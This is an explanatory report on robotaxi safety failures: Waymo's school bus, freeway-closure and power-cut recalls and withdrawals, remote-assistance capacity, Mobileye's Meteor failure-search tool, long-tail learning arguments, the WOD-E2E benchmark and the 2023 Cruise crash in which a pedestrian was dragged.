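Waymo can check more thoroughly, because its cars record their own encounters with buses. NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how Waymo first learned of each incident, but neither answer is public. The number of encounters would allow a proper comparison of failure rates before and after the fix. The second answer would show how many violations Waymo found itself and how many it learned about from a school district or a television station.

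Federal crash reports could not have supplied this evidence, because the cars didn't hit anything. Outsiders could follow the problem in detail only because Austin had already bought cameras to catch human drivers. No similar network films cars that misread a road worker's hand signals or drive through a funeral procession. If a fix for one of those mistakes failed, the public might not find out until a car hit somebody.

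## Closed freeways and a city power cut

Waymo kept its cars on the road during school bus hours while it worked on its school bus software. But after its cars began driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026, it twice took them off the freeways. It had also suspended its San Francisco service during a power cut in December 2025, after some of its cars stopped at dark traffic signals and stayed there. Withdrawing service reduces the danger even if no one yet understands the failure, but the company must later make the difficult decision that the cars are ready to return.

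### Thirteen entries in the spring of 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

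Waymo gave these dates in its recall filing of 17 June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo describes the defect as vehicles entering freeway construction zones and driving through them at speed. It attributes this to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which a rule about not blocking priority vehicles overrode the rule about staying stopped.

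A passenger's account fits that explanation. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, said in The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near where lanes were merging. It may have been responding to the traffic around it when it went through the cones.

The filing begins with a Waymo safety committee reviewing the events and doesn't say how the company first learned of them. Some of the events had outside witnesses. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes police following a car carrying a couple through a construction zone. The filing lists no collisions or injuries.

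Waymo had no finished remedy on 17 June. In the amended version that NHTSA published on 2 July, Waymo reported that it had begun updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more once a car has entered a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public freeway trips resumed in late July, starting in Phoenix.

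### The second withdrawal

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November.

By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, was considering two incidents. Potter describes both in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. An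 officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It found that Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

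Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The article mentions no injuries.

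| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Fix | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Car may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed | Software on all cars by 29 June | No collision or injury listed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Car may enter a closed lane and continue in it | None by 30 November; cars kept off freeways | No collisions or injuries |
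| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Car may fail to stay stopped for hand signals | Software on all cars by 6 November | One collision |

The June fix didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after the fix, or how many closures they handled correctly. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't address the DMV's concern.

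### A familiar hazard in unfamiliar forms

Waymo's engineers knew about roadworks before April 2026, and closed lanes were a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448. But closures take so many forms that a developer can know about the hazard without having covered every situation in which it arises.

The Phoenix cars missed signs at a ramp. The Bay Area cars went between cones beside an open lane. On Interstate 280 there were no cones or signs, and the closure was a moving line of police vehicles that no map could have shown. Closures can differ in their warning signs, barriers, affected lanes and lighting, in who is directing traffic, and in whether they move. If each of these six features had four common forms, there would be 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. A person treats nearly all of them alike, because each means the road ahead is closed. Software that has learned from examples may handle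 hundreds of them and still fail to recognize another.

The roadwork simulations by Ghosh and colleagues show how this can happen. They scored each planning program in two ways. In the first, only the lanes that the human driver had followed through the roadworks counted as drivable, and the best program strayed outside them in 17.8% of scenes. In the second, every lane on the map counted, and the figure fell to 1.2%. Nearly all of its departures were therefore into mapped lanes that the driver had not used. The researchers think that following the centre lines of mapped lanes helps these programs in ordinary driving but hinders them when cones redirect the traffic.

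The 13 robotaxi entries in spring happened on only three days. Cars running the same software tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the 13 entries may represent only three or four different situations. The repetition also gives the company a chance to route the rest of the fleet away if it notices the first entry quickly.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so.

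Waymo gave its account in a blog post a few days later. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At some signals, cars sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion.

City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads so that emergency crews could get through. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the streets. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It resumed service the next day.

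The software had a correct rule for dark signals, and most crossings went well. The confirmation requests caused the failure. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they made sense for a single car at a broken signal. When hundreds of cars met dark signals across a whole district, the requests left cars standing in the road. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively, and would revise its confirmation rules to suit the size of its fleet.

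### What remote assistants do

Operators describe remote assistance as advice, and Waymo has compared it to phoning a friend. The car sends a question, and an assistant looks at the camera views and answers or suggests a path. The assistant doesn't steer or brake, and the ADS keeps driving and may reject the suggestion.

Koopman thinks this description understates the assistants' role. If a car can't detect whether a light is red and refers the question to an assistant, the assistant's answer determines whether the car enters the junction. He regards today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and doubts that they could operate generally without remote assistants. For him the questions are whether such a hybrid can be safe enough and whether it can operate with few enough assistants to make money.

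Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that once ran a rival service, said in 2023 that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures are average workloads, so they are little help in estimating how long a car waits when many cars need help at once.

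Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work, and Waymo's failures illustrate how each can be hard to meet.

The car has to detect when it needs help. Koopman considers this a huge technical problem because machine learning can be so over-confident. If the car fails to recognise that a ramp is closed, nothing triggers a request for help, so even an excellent assistant may not be alerted until the car is among the construction vehicles.

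Next, the assistant has to understand the scene, which may require looking at what happened before the request. In one of Koopman's examples, the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. An assistant who sees only the live view might mistake a closed, empty freeway lane for an open one.

The assistant also needs the time and the means to act. Koopman estimates that understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 580 metres in 20 seconds, so an assistant is unlikely to stop it from entering a closure unless the car slows down first. Waymo's decision in June to have its cars slow down in suspected construction zones was therefore sensible. An assistant may also lack the means to help, for example if company policy forbids moving a car remotely. In the power cut, assistants lacked time, because each car had to wait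 its turn for help.

Finally, the assistant's answer has to be right. In Austin, an assistant gave a wrong answer after misjudging the school bus signals. Koopman accepts that assistants will still make some mistakes like this even if companies train and monitor them well.

### Why many cars asking at once breaks the plan

A company can have far fewer assistants than cars because the cars seldom need help at the same time. Suppose there are 1,000 cars in a city, each needs help once every 100 minutes, and each answer takes one minute. On average, 10 assistants are needed. If the requests are independent, the number needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2. With 20 assistants on duty, fewer than one request in 200 would have to wait.

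This arrangement looks even better as the fleet grows. With 10,000 cars, the average need is 100 assistants and the standard deviation is only 10, so about 130 assistants give a similar margin. That is only six and a half times as many assistants for ten times as many cars.

Now suppose that the power fails across the city of 1,000 cars, and each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving instead of every 100. The 20 assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Once a queue has formed, the average wait W satisfies:

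1,000 cars = 20 requests per minute × (10 minutes driving + W + 1 minute being helped)

This gives a wait of 39 minutes. At any moment about 200 cars are driving, 20 are getting help, and 780 are standing still. Requests per mile have risen tenfold, and a staff with twice the capacity it normally needs can keep only a fifth of the fleet moving. Answering every request without delay would keep about 91 assistants busy on average, which is more than Waymo's worldwide shift of 70. The rates in this example are invented, so it does not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco, but it shows how a surge in requests can quickly overwhelm a staff with spare capacity.

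The independence assumption causes the error. Let p be the chance that a given car needs help at a given moment, N the number of cars, and r the correlation between any two cars' needs. The variance of the number needing help is:

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

For 1,000 independent cars with p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3.1. A correlation of only 0.01, too small to notice by watching a few cars, raises it to 10.4. For 10,000 cars, the same correlation raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100, as large as the average. The savings from growth then disappear because a larger fleet no longer evens out the demand.

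Ordinary operating data won't reveal this correlation, because on most days the cars request help almost independently, so planners have to think of the shared causes themselves. Koopman urges companies to arrange enough assistants for the surge in requests that a power cut, for example, would cause. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network that carries the requests, and then extra assistants would not help.

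A better solution is to reduce the number of confirmation requests. A single message about a power cut can replace hundreds of them, and Waymo's planned update works on this principle. More cars would then cross dark junctions without a person checking. That is reasonable if the 7,000 crossings were as successful as Waymo suggests, but less so for situations the cars have rarely encountered.

### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

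When Waymo takes its cars off freeways, it narrows their ODD. The great advantage of this is that it can be done quickly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. The software remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May. By comparison, Waymo took eight weeks to diagnose and finish repairing the first school bus defect, and its cars continued to encounter school buses during that time.

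A restriction is also easier to verify than a software repair. An inspector only needs to know where a car has been to check that it stays off freeways, but needs a large and varied set of closures to check that it recognises closed lanes.

A company can exclude only the conditions it can identify in advance. It can locate freeways on a map and anticipate floods after heavy rain, but a power cut can begin without warning while hundreds of cars are carrying passengers. To withdraw the cars at that point, the company has to find each one a place to stop, possibly with help from remote assistants who are already overloaded.

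Under rules from April 2026, local emergency officials in California can themselves declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, Sierra Daily News reports. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies then have two minutes to send their fleets that instruction. This should keep more cars from entering a blacked-out district. It will do less for a car already there in a long queue for assistance, so the rules' new standards for remote staff also matter.

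Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A robotaxi that can't use the freeway takes city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, and some passengers will choose a human driver instead. American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a long ban could add some risk even while it keeps robotaxis out of construction zones. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two effects. In the meantime, the workers in those zones have a strong claim to protection because they didn't choose to take part in the service.

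The more lasting harm is that driverless cars gain no experience with new kinds of freeway closure while they stay off the freeways. The share of closures that the software has never encountered therefore stays the same, and it may grow as road crews change their methods.

Waymo has ways to limit this loss. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and scenes reconstructed from dashcam video can add closures from cities where it has never driven. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000 would require them to handle about 3,000 closures without a failure. A hundred supervised cars that each handle two closures a night would reach that number in 15 nights.

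That calculation again assumes that the 3,000 successes are independent. If the cars pass the same 20 construction sites every night, those successes are evidence about roughly 20 situations, and the next failure may come at a site laid out differently. Supervision also limits what the test can record, because a specialist who sees the car heading for the cones will take over. The developer then learns that the car was about to make a mistake, but has to use simulation to find out what it would have done inside the zone.

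Waymo's first return to the freeways shows how hard it is to judge when there is enough evidence. The cars went back nine days after the rollout of the June software began, and by autumn they were entering closed lanes again. The DMV has asked for proof of reliability before the next return but has not said publicly how many closures, or how many kinds of closure, the cars must handle correctly.

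## Mobileye's Meteor and the use of fleet data to find failures

A company that wants its cars to recognise more kinds of freeway closure needs recordings of closures, and its own fleet can supply some of them. In May 2026 Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers, described a tool called Meteor that searches fleet recordings for failures with almost no human help. Mobileye argues that a developer can use Meteor to identify the rare situations a car handles badly and train the car on each. If developers can do this, Koopman's argument is much weaker.

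### The fleet data loop

The loop begins in the car, where software detects a trigger, such as hard braking, and saves a clip of the seconds before and after it. The car uploads the clip to a data centre, where programs label the objects in it and sort it by features such as road type and weather.

General Motors runs a loop of this kind with hundreds of test vehicles. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's software picks out near misses, ambulances and hard braking as recordings arrive. If engineers find a clip in which the car misjudged a piece of debris, they will want hundreds more like it, but they can't watch millions of clips to find them.

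GM's system therefore searches in stages, starting with the cheapest. A program first finds the objects in every image and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar objects. This costs less than a dollar per million embeddings. The system also converts an engineer's written query into an embedding and retrieves the images whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It sends only the best matches to a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images. It also sends the surrounding seconds of video, because a single image can't show whether one vehicle reacted to another.

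Engineers add the chosen clips to the training data and retrain the software. Before release, they rerun stored situations as regression tests, because fixing one failure can cause others. In *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a planning program that stayed put in 84% of 82 scenes where it should have set off. Their correction reduced this to 17%, but in 22 scenes where the program should have waited, it increased the rate of setting off from 5% to 32%.

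After release, the company still has to check the repair on the road, where Waymo's first school bus fix fell short.

### What triggers catch and what they miss

Each common trigger responds to a different sign of trouble.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or swerving | Hazards that the car noticed late | Mistakes at a steady speed |
| Human takeover | Behaviour that worried the person at the wheel | Mistakes the person overlooked, and everything in a car with no driver |
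| Disagreement between two models | Objects that only one of them detected | Mistakes that both learned from the same data |
| Request for remote assistance | Situations in which the car was unsure | Mistakes the car made confidently |

A confident mistake with no consequence may set off none of them. If a car drives smoothly past a stopped school bus and no child steps out, the car doesn't brake and nobody takes over. A second model trained on the same examples may not flag the manoeuvre either. The car then deletes the recording, although the same mistake could injure a child the next day.

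A similar gap can arise when people select clips for research. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20,000 rare scenes from the driving logs of Motional, a self-driving company. It includes an unusual event only if the car changed its behaviour in response. This sensibly excludes oddities that don't affect driving, but it also excludes events that the car should have reacted to but didn't.

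Saving clips at random avoids this bias but is slow. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in spring 2026, and mishandles a certain situation once every million miles. If the cars save one moment in every thousand at random, they will record that failure about once every five years.

### Why Mobileye thinks more data is too slow

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, present Mobileye's case for searching for failures instead of simply collecting more data. They observe that a neural network's error tends to fall as a small power of the amount of training data. If the error is proportional to T^(−0.1), where T is the number of training examples, reducing it from one in 100 to one in a million takes 10^40 times as much data.

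Their companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), offers an explanation using a simple network. Nine out of ten of the network's training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers. On a real road, for example, a driver could either pass a parked van or wait behind it, but the recording shows only the choice that one driver made. Even after the network has learned that both answers are acceptable, each new example pushes its settings towards one or the other, and these random pushes disturb what it is learning about rare situations.

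Let p_i be the share of examples that belong to rare type i. After T examples, the useful pushes for that type add up to about p_i × T. The random pushes partly cancel, leaving about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore:

p_i × T / √(T/d) = p_i × √(T × d)

The network learns the type once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes T ≈ 1/(d × p_i²) examples, so a type that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

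Now suppose that the rare types follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^(−b). After T examples the network has learned the types down to a rank proportional to T^(1/(2b)). The types beyond that rank make up the remaining error:

error ∝ T^(−(b−1)/(2b))

The exponent is 0.25 at b = 2 and 0.1 at b = 1.25. The exponent for the missing mass is twice as large, because there a single sighting was enough to deal with a type. At b = 1.25, ten times as much data reduces the error by only 21%, compared with 37% for the missing mass.

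This derivation shows how ambiguous examples could slow learning, but it doesn't measure how fast driving software learns. In the model, every rare type has its own arbitrary answer, so nothing the network learns about one helps with another. Real networks generalise to some extent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also didn't measure b on the road. They note that a value of 1.25 gives an exponent in the range researchers have found for large language models.

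Even that range is questionable. The essays cite the Chinchilla study of language models for an exponent below 0.1, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that study in 2022, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data. A hundredfold reduction in error would then take about 14 million times as much data, rather than the 10^20 times implied by an exponent of 0.1. That is still far more than a company could collect by enlarging its fleet, so Mobileye's practical conclusion holds.

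### Why average error hides a repeatable failure

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also object to minimising the average error over all examples, as training normally does. They imagine a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing the traffic. Suppose one example in ten million shows such a scene and the car fails every time. Correcting the failure would improve the average by only one part in ten million, so training gives the failure almost no weight.

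They propose minimising the error on the worst scenario instead:

minimise over θ: max over s in S of (average error on G(s))

Here θ stands for the network's settings, S is a set of scenarios that someone can name, and G(s) is a collection of variations on scenario s. The fallen motorcyclist now counts fully, however rarely the scene occurs. Averaging within each scenario keeps one mislabelled image from dominating. Boosting, an older method, gives extra weight to individual examples that a model gets wrong, so it can fit the model to faulty labels. It also uses only the examples already in the training set.

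The proposal ignores how often scenarios occur, so an aeroplane on the road counts as much as a child behind a parked car. A scenario that no system could handle well, such as very dense fog, could take up effort indefinitely. A developer would have to balance this aim against average performance, and the essays don't explain how Mobileye does so. The formula also protects only against scenarios in S, so a person or an automated process has to add them to the set.

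### Meteor at work

Meteor is an AI agent meant to fill S by searching millions of hours of driving video. For each clip, a vision-language model has written a description of about 120 words and scored features such as visibility and rarity. In 2022 Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, reported that engineers could already search 200 petabytes of recordings in ordinary language, but Meteor chooses what to search for itself.

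In one of Mobileye's examples, the agent examines the perception model's errors on its training set and hypothesizes that the model relies on seeing a head, a torso and legs, so it gives too little weight to partly hidden people. The agent then writes search queries, among them "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". It ranks the results and runs the model on the most informative ones. If the error is significantly worse than average, the agent accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it treats the original failure as a one-off.

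The accepted clips go into training. If there are too few, a second tool called Genario generates more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) illustrates this step with small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Genario varies their shape, size and position, and shows them at night or in rain, snow, glare and fog. The learner trains on the real and generated examples, and Meteor looks for the next weakness.

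This process can catch some confident mistakes that triggers miss, because Meteor compares the model's output with a label and doesn't need the car to brake. However, the clip must already be in the training set and have a correct label. If the automatic labelling also missed the half-hidden pedestrian, Meteor has no error to examine.

In both examples, the car failed to detect something. Mistakes in behaviour are harder to label. Waymo's cars often responded to a stopped school bus but then drove on too early. A correct label for the bus would not have exposed that mistake. The system would also have needed a record of how long the car should have waited.

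### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail "is huge, but it is enumerable" with the right tools. They support this with a small gallery of scenarios that Meteor found, including passengers spilling out of a bus and an aeroplane on a road. Mobileye's accounts don't give error rates before and after retraining or say how many scenarios were found. Mobileye is also describing its own product and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It plans to compete with the carmakers it supplies, according to *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026).

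The claim is also partly true by definition. *Driving The Long Tail* defines a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, and Mobileye adds that Meteor does not pursue "black swans", its term for essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. The agent can therefore name every failure within Meteor's scope. Koopman's argument raises the separate question of how much risk lies outside that scope.

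Mobileye's own power law suggests that a complete list of the types of rare situations would be difficult to make. With b = 1.25 and unlimited types, the 5,700 most common types cover 90% of rare situations, but covering 99% takes about 57 million.

The best answer to this arithmetic is that one name, such as "partly hidden pedestrian", can cover a huge number of types, and one round of training might help with them all. Published results from elsewhere give this idea some support. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to a fifth of their training clips, their planner's score on rare scenes fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. This suggests varied examples of one named hazard are useful, although the limit also left the planner with less data overall. However, Waymo's cars kept failing at some versions of another named hazard, "stopped school bus", after a fix.

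### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Waymo has published a collection of rare driving situations that outsiders can use to test their own software. To build it, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs with rules such as "uniformed pedestrians directing traffic". The rules matched 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or one mile in every 3,100. Waymo's page for a related contest, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the mileages work out to 0.03%.

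These scenes are much more common than the surprises in Koopman's example, which occur once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four miles of such scenes in that time. The collection is therefore a better test of uncommon situations than of extremely rare ones.

The dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, in 11 clusters. For a chosen moment in each clip, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, with 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A program plans the next five seconds, and if its plan stays close to a rated path, it receives that path's score. The score falls with distance from the rated paths, but never below 4.

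The best published score on the hidden test scenes rose from 7.99 in 2025 to 8.14 in October 2026. Seo and Joa (2026) achieved the higher score in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chip company Nvidia. Bao and colleagues also tested a version of Alpamayo and published its scores by cluster, which averaged 7.81.

| Cluster | Example of a scene | Score |
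|---|---|---|
| Single-lane manoeuvres | An open car door on a narrow road | 8.40 |
| Construction | A closure that changes the route | 8.38 |
| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle blocking the road | 8.06 |
| Foreign object debris | An animal or a large box in the road | 8.02 |
| Cut-ins | A vehicle cutting aggressively into the lane | 7.96 |
| Pedestrians | A person crossing in poor visibility | 7.84 |
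| Intersections | A turn across traffic with a limited view | 7.83 |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Merging on a freeway | 7.72 |
| Cyclists | A cyclist losing control nearby | 7.67 |
| Others | Scenes that fit no other cluster | 7.19 |
| Spotlight | Hand-picked scenes, found by asking an AI model for rare objects | 6.78 |

The two clusters that don't correspond to a standard type of hazard have the lowest scores. Part of the gap arises because people chose the Spotlight scenes for being challenging. Still, the pattern is consistent with the concern that the categories of rare situations people think of first are easier than the rest. The published rules also don't mention stopped school buses or dark traffic signals, though such scenes may have entered the collection another way.

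### A better score and a safer car

A higher score means that a program's plans are closer to paths that people rated well. Waymo has some evidence that this matters for safety. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, the path with the best rating score was also the best path in a simulation with reacting traffic in 82% of cases. With an older measure, the distance from the path that the car actually drove, the two matched in only 51% of cases.

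*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports dangers that the score had missed. The study compared the plans of two leading programs with the expert path in 151 of Waymo's scenes. Reviewers judged that 65% of one program's plans and 51% of the other's added at least one threat. Even among the highest-scoring plans, 40% did. The reviewers had instructions to flag every plausible threat, and many of the threats were minor faults in driving quality. Threats of collision appeared in 17% and 9% of the plans, which is still high for top-ranked programs.

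No benchmark of this kind can give a crash rate. The programs' plans never move a car, so a small error can't grow into a large one as it might on the road. The final score also gives each of the 11 clusters equal weight, regardless of how often its scenes occur or how much harm they cause. A program could therefore raise its score by handling open car doors better, even if it became worse at something that kills more people.

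### Models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Some developers hope to handle rare situations without a complete list of them. A model with general knowledge of the world might correctly interpret a road worker's gesture even if the gesture appears in no training clip. Several recent driving models therefore generate a short explanation of the scene before they plan a path.

The 2026 tests suggest that planners benefit more from training on explanations than from writing them while driving. Huang and colleagues trained one planner on recorded paths alone and another on the same paths with explanations of the scene, the decision and the alternatives. The explanations raised the score from 65.0 to 73.1, although neither planner wrote any text while driving. In a separate comparison, a planner that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.2, against 70.9 for one that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds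 per plan instead of 0.2, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds.

Seo and Joa found a modest benefit from written reasoning in a simulator where the model's decisions did move the car. With its reasoning removed, Alpamayo completed 243 of 300 scenes without causing a crash or leaving the road. It completed 252 with reasoning, and 262 when a controller adjusted how strongly the reasoning influenced each plan. They ran each setting only once per scene, so chance could explain gaps of about ten scenes.

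The controller was useful because the explanations are often wrong. Seo and Joa cite a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's explanations matched the scene, and they show that even a correct explanation can lead to a poor plan. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), warns against calling a model a breakthrough when its explanations are good but its paths are mediocre. Reasoning may widen the range of new situations a car can handle, but these results don't show that it can replace the search for failures.

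### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they don't need a complete list. Koopman's example assumes that each repair covers only one type of surprise, but Meteor tries to start from one failure and find or generate others of the same class before a car encounters them. If this works even half the time, Mobileye will progress much faster than a company that waits for each failure to happen on the road.

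They can also argue that people don't have to think of every category, because Meteor generates its own, including torsos without legs, which few engineers would have thought to search for. The perception model doesn't have to be perfect either. Mobileye says it uses learned models as components of a larger system designed for safety, so other parts may prevent a crash when one component fails.

This is a good argument for using such tools, and the other cases support it. Waymo might have avoided its second withdrawal if an agent had gathered every kind of freeway closure in the fleet's recordings. But Liu and colleagues at General Motors acknowledge that a model searching video can miss subtle, safety-critical events unless its instructions are extremely specific. Someone may therefore need to know quite precisely what to look for, which is hardest for failures nobody has noticed.

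Mobileye could test its larger claim by freezing its list of named scenarios and counting how many later failures fall outside it. It would have to count only failures it learned about from sources other than Meteor, such as crash reports or complaints, because any failure that Meteor finds already has a name.

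## The Cruise crash of 2023 and crash reporting in the United States

Crash reports can reveal failures that a developer's own tools have missed, but only if the company describes what its car did. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging.

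Most of the public evidence comes from two reviews that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined how the car behaved. Cruise filed both reviews with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in the state (Cruise, 2024). Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those of General Motors. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Koopman (2024) combines the two reviews into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

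### How the car came to drag a pedestrian

The Cruise car, which was empty, was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb, beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
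|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops with her underneath |
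| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car accelerated towards the woman while she was in its lane because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and the extra speed left the car less time to react to anything unexpected.

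The software then tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her as a person 0.3 seconds before the second impact. It braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead.

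In its public statement, Cruise called this second impact unavoidable. Koopman concludes from Exponent's figures that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, even allowing for the delay before the brakes take effect. Stopping from 18.4 miles an hour in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 0.53 g, or about 0.7 g if the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. That is hard braking, but it is possible on a dry road. A human driver could not have reacted so quickly. However, Exponent accepted that some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation, and a driver who saw the Nissan hit someone in the next lane would have had almost three seconds to do so.

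Cruise's software made its worst error after the impact. It chose its response based on where the car had been hit. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over.

The software located the impact using its record of nearby objects in the moments before contact. The woman was so close that the car hid most of her from its lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but its map did not show this. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving off.

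A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped only because it detected its wheels turning at different rates and treated this as a problem with the vehicle. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

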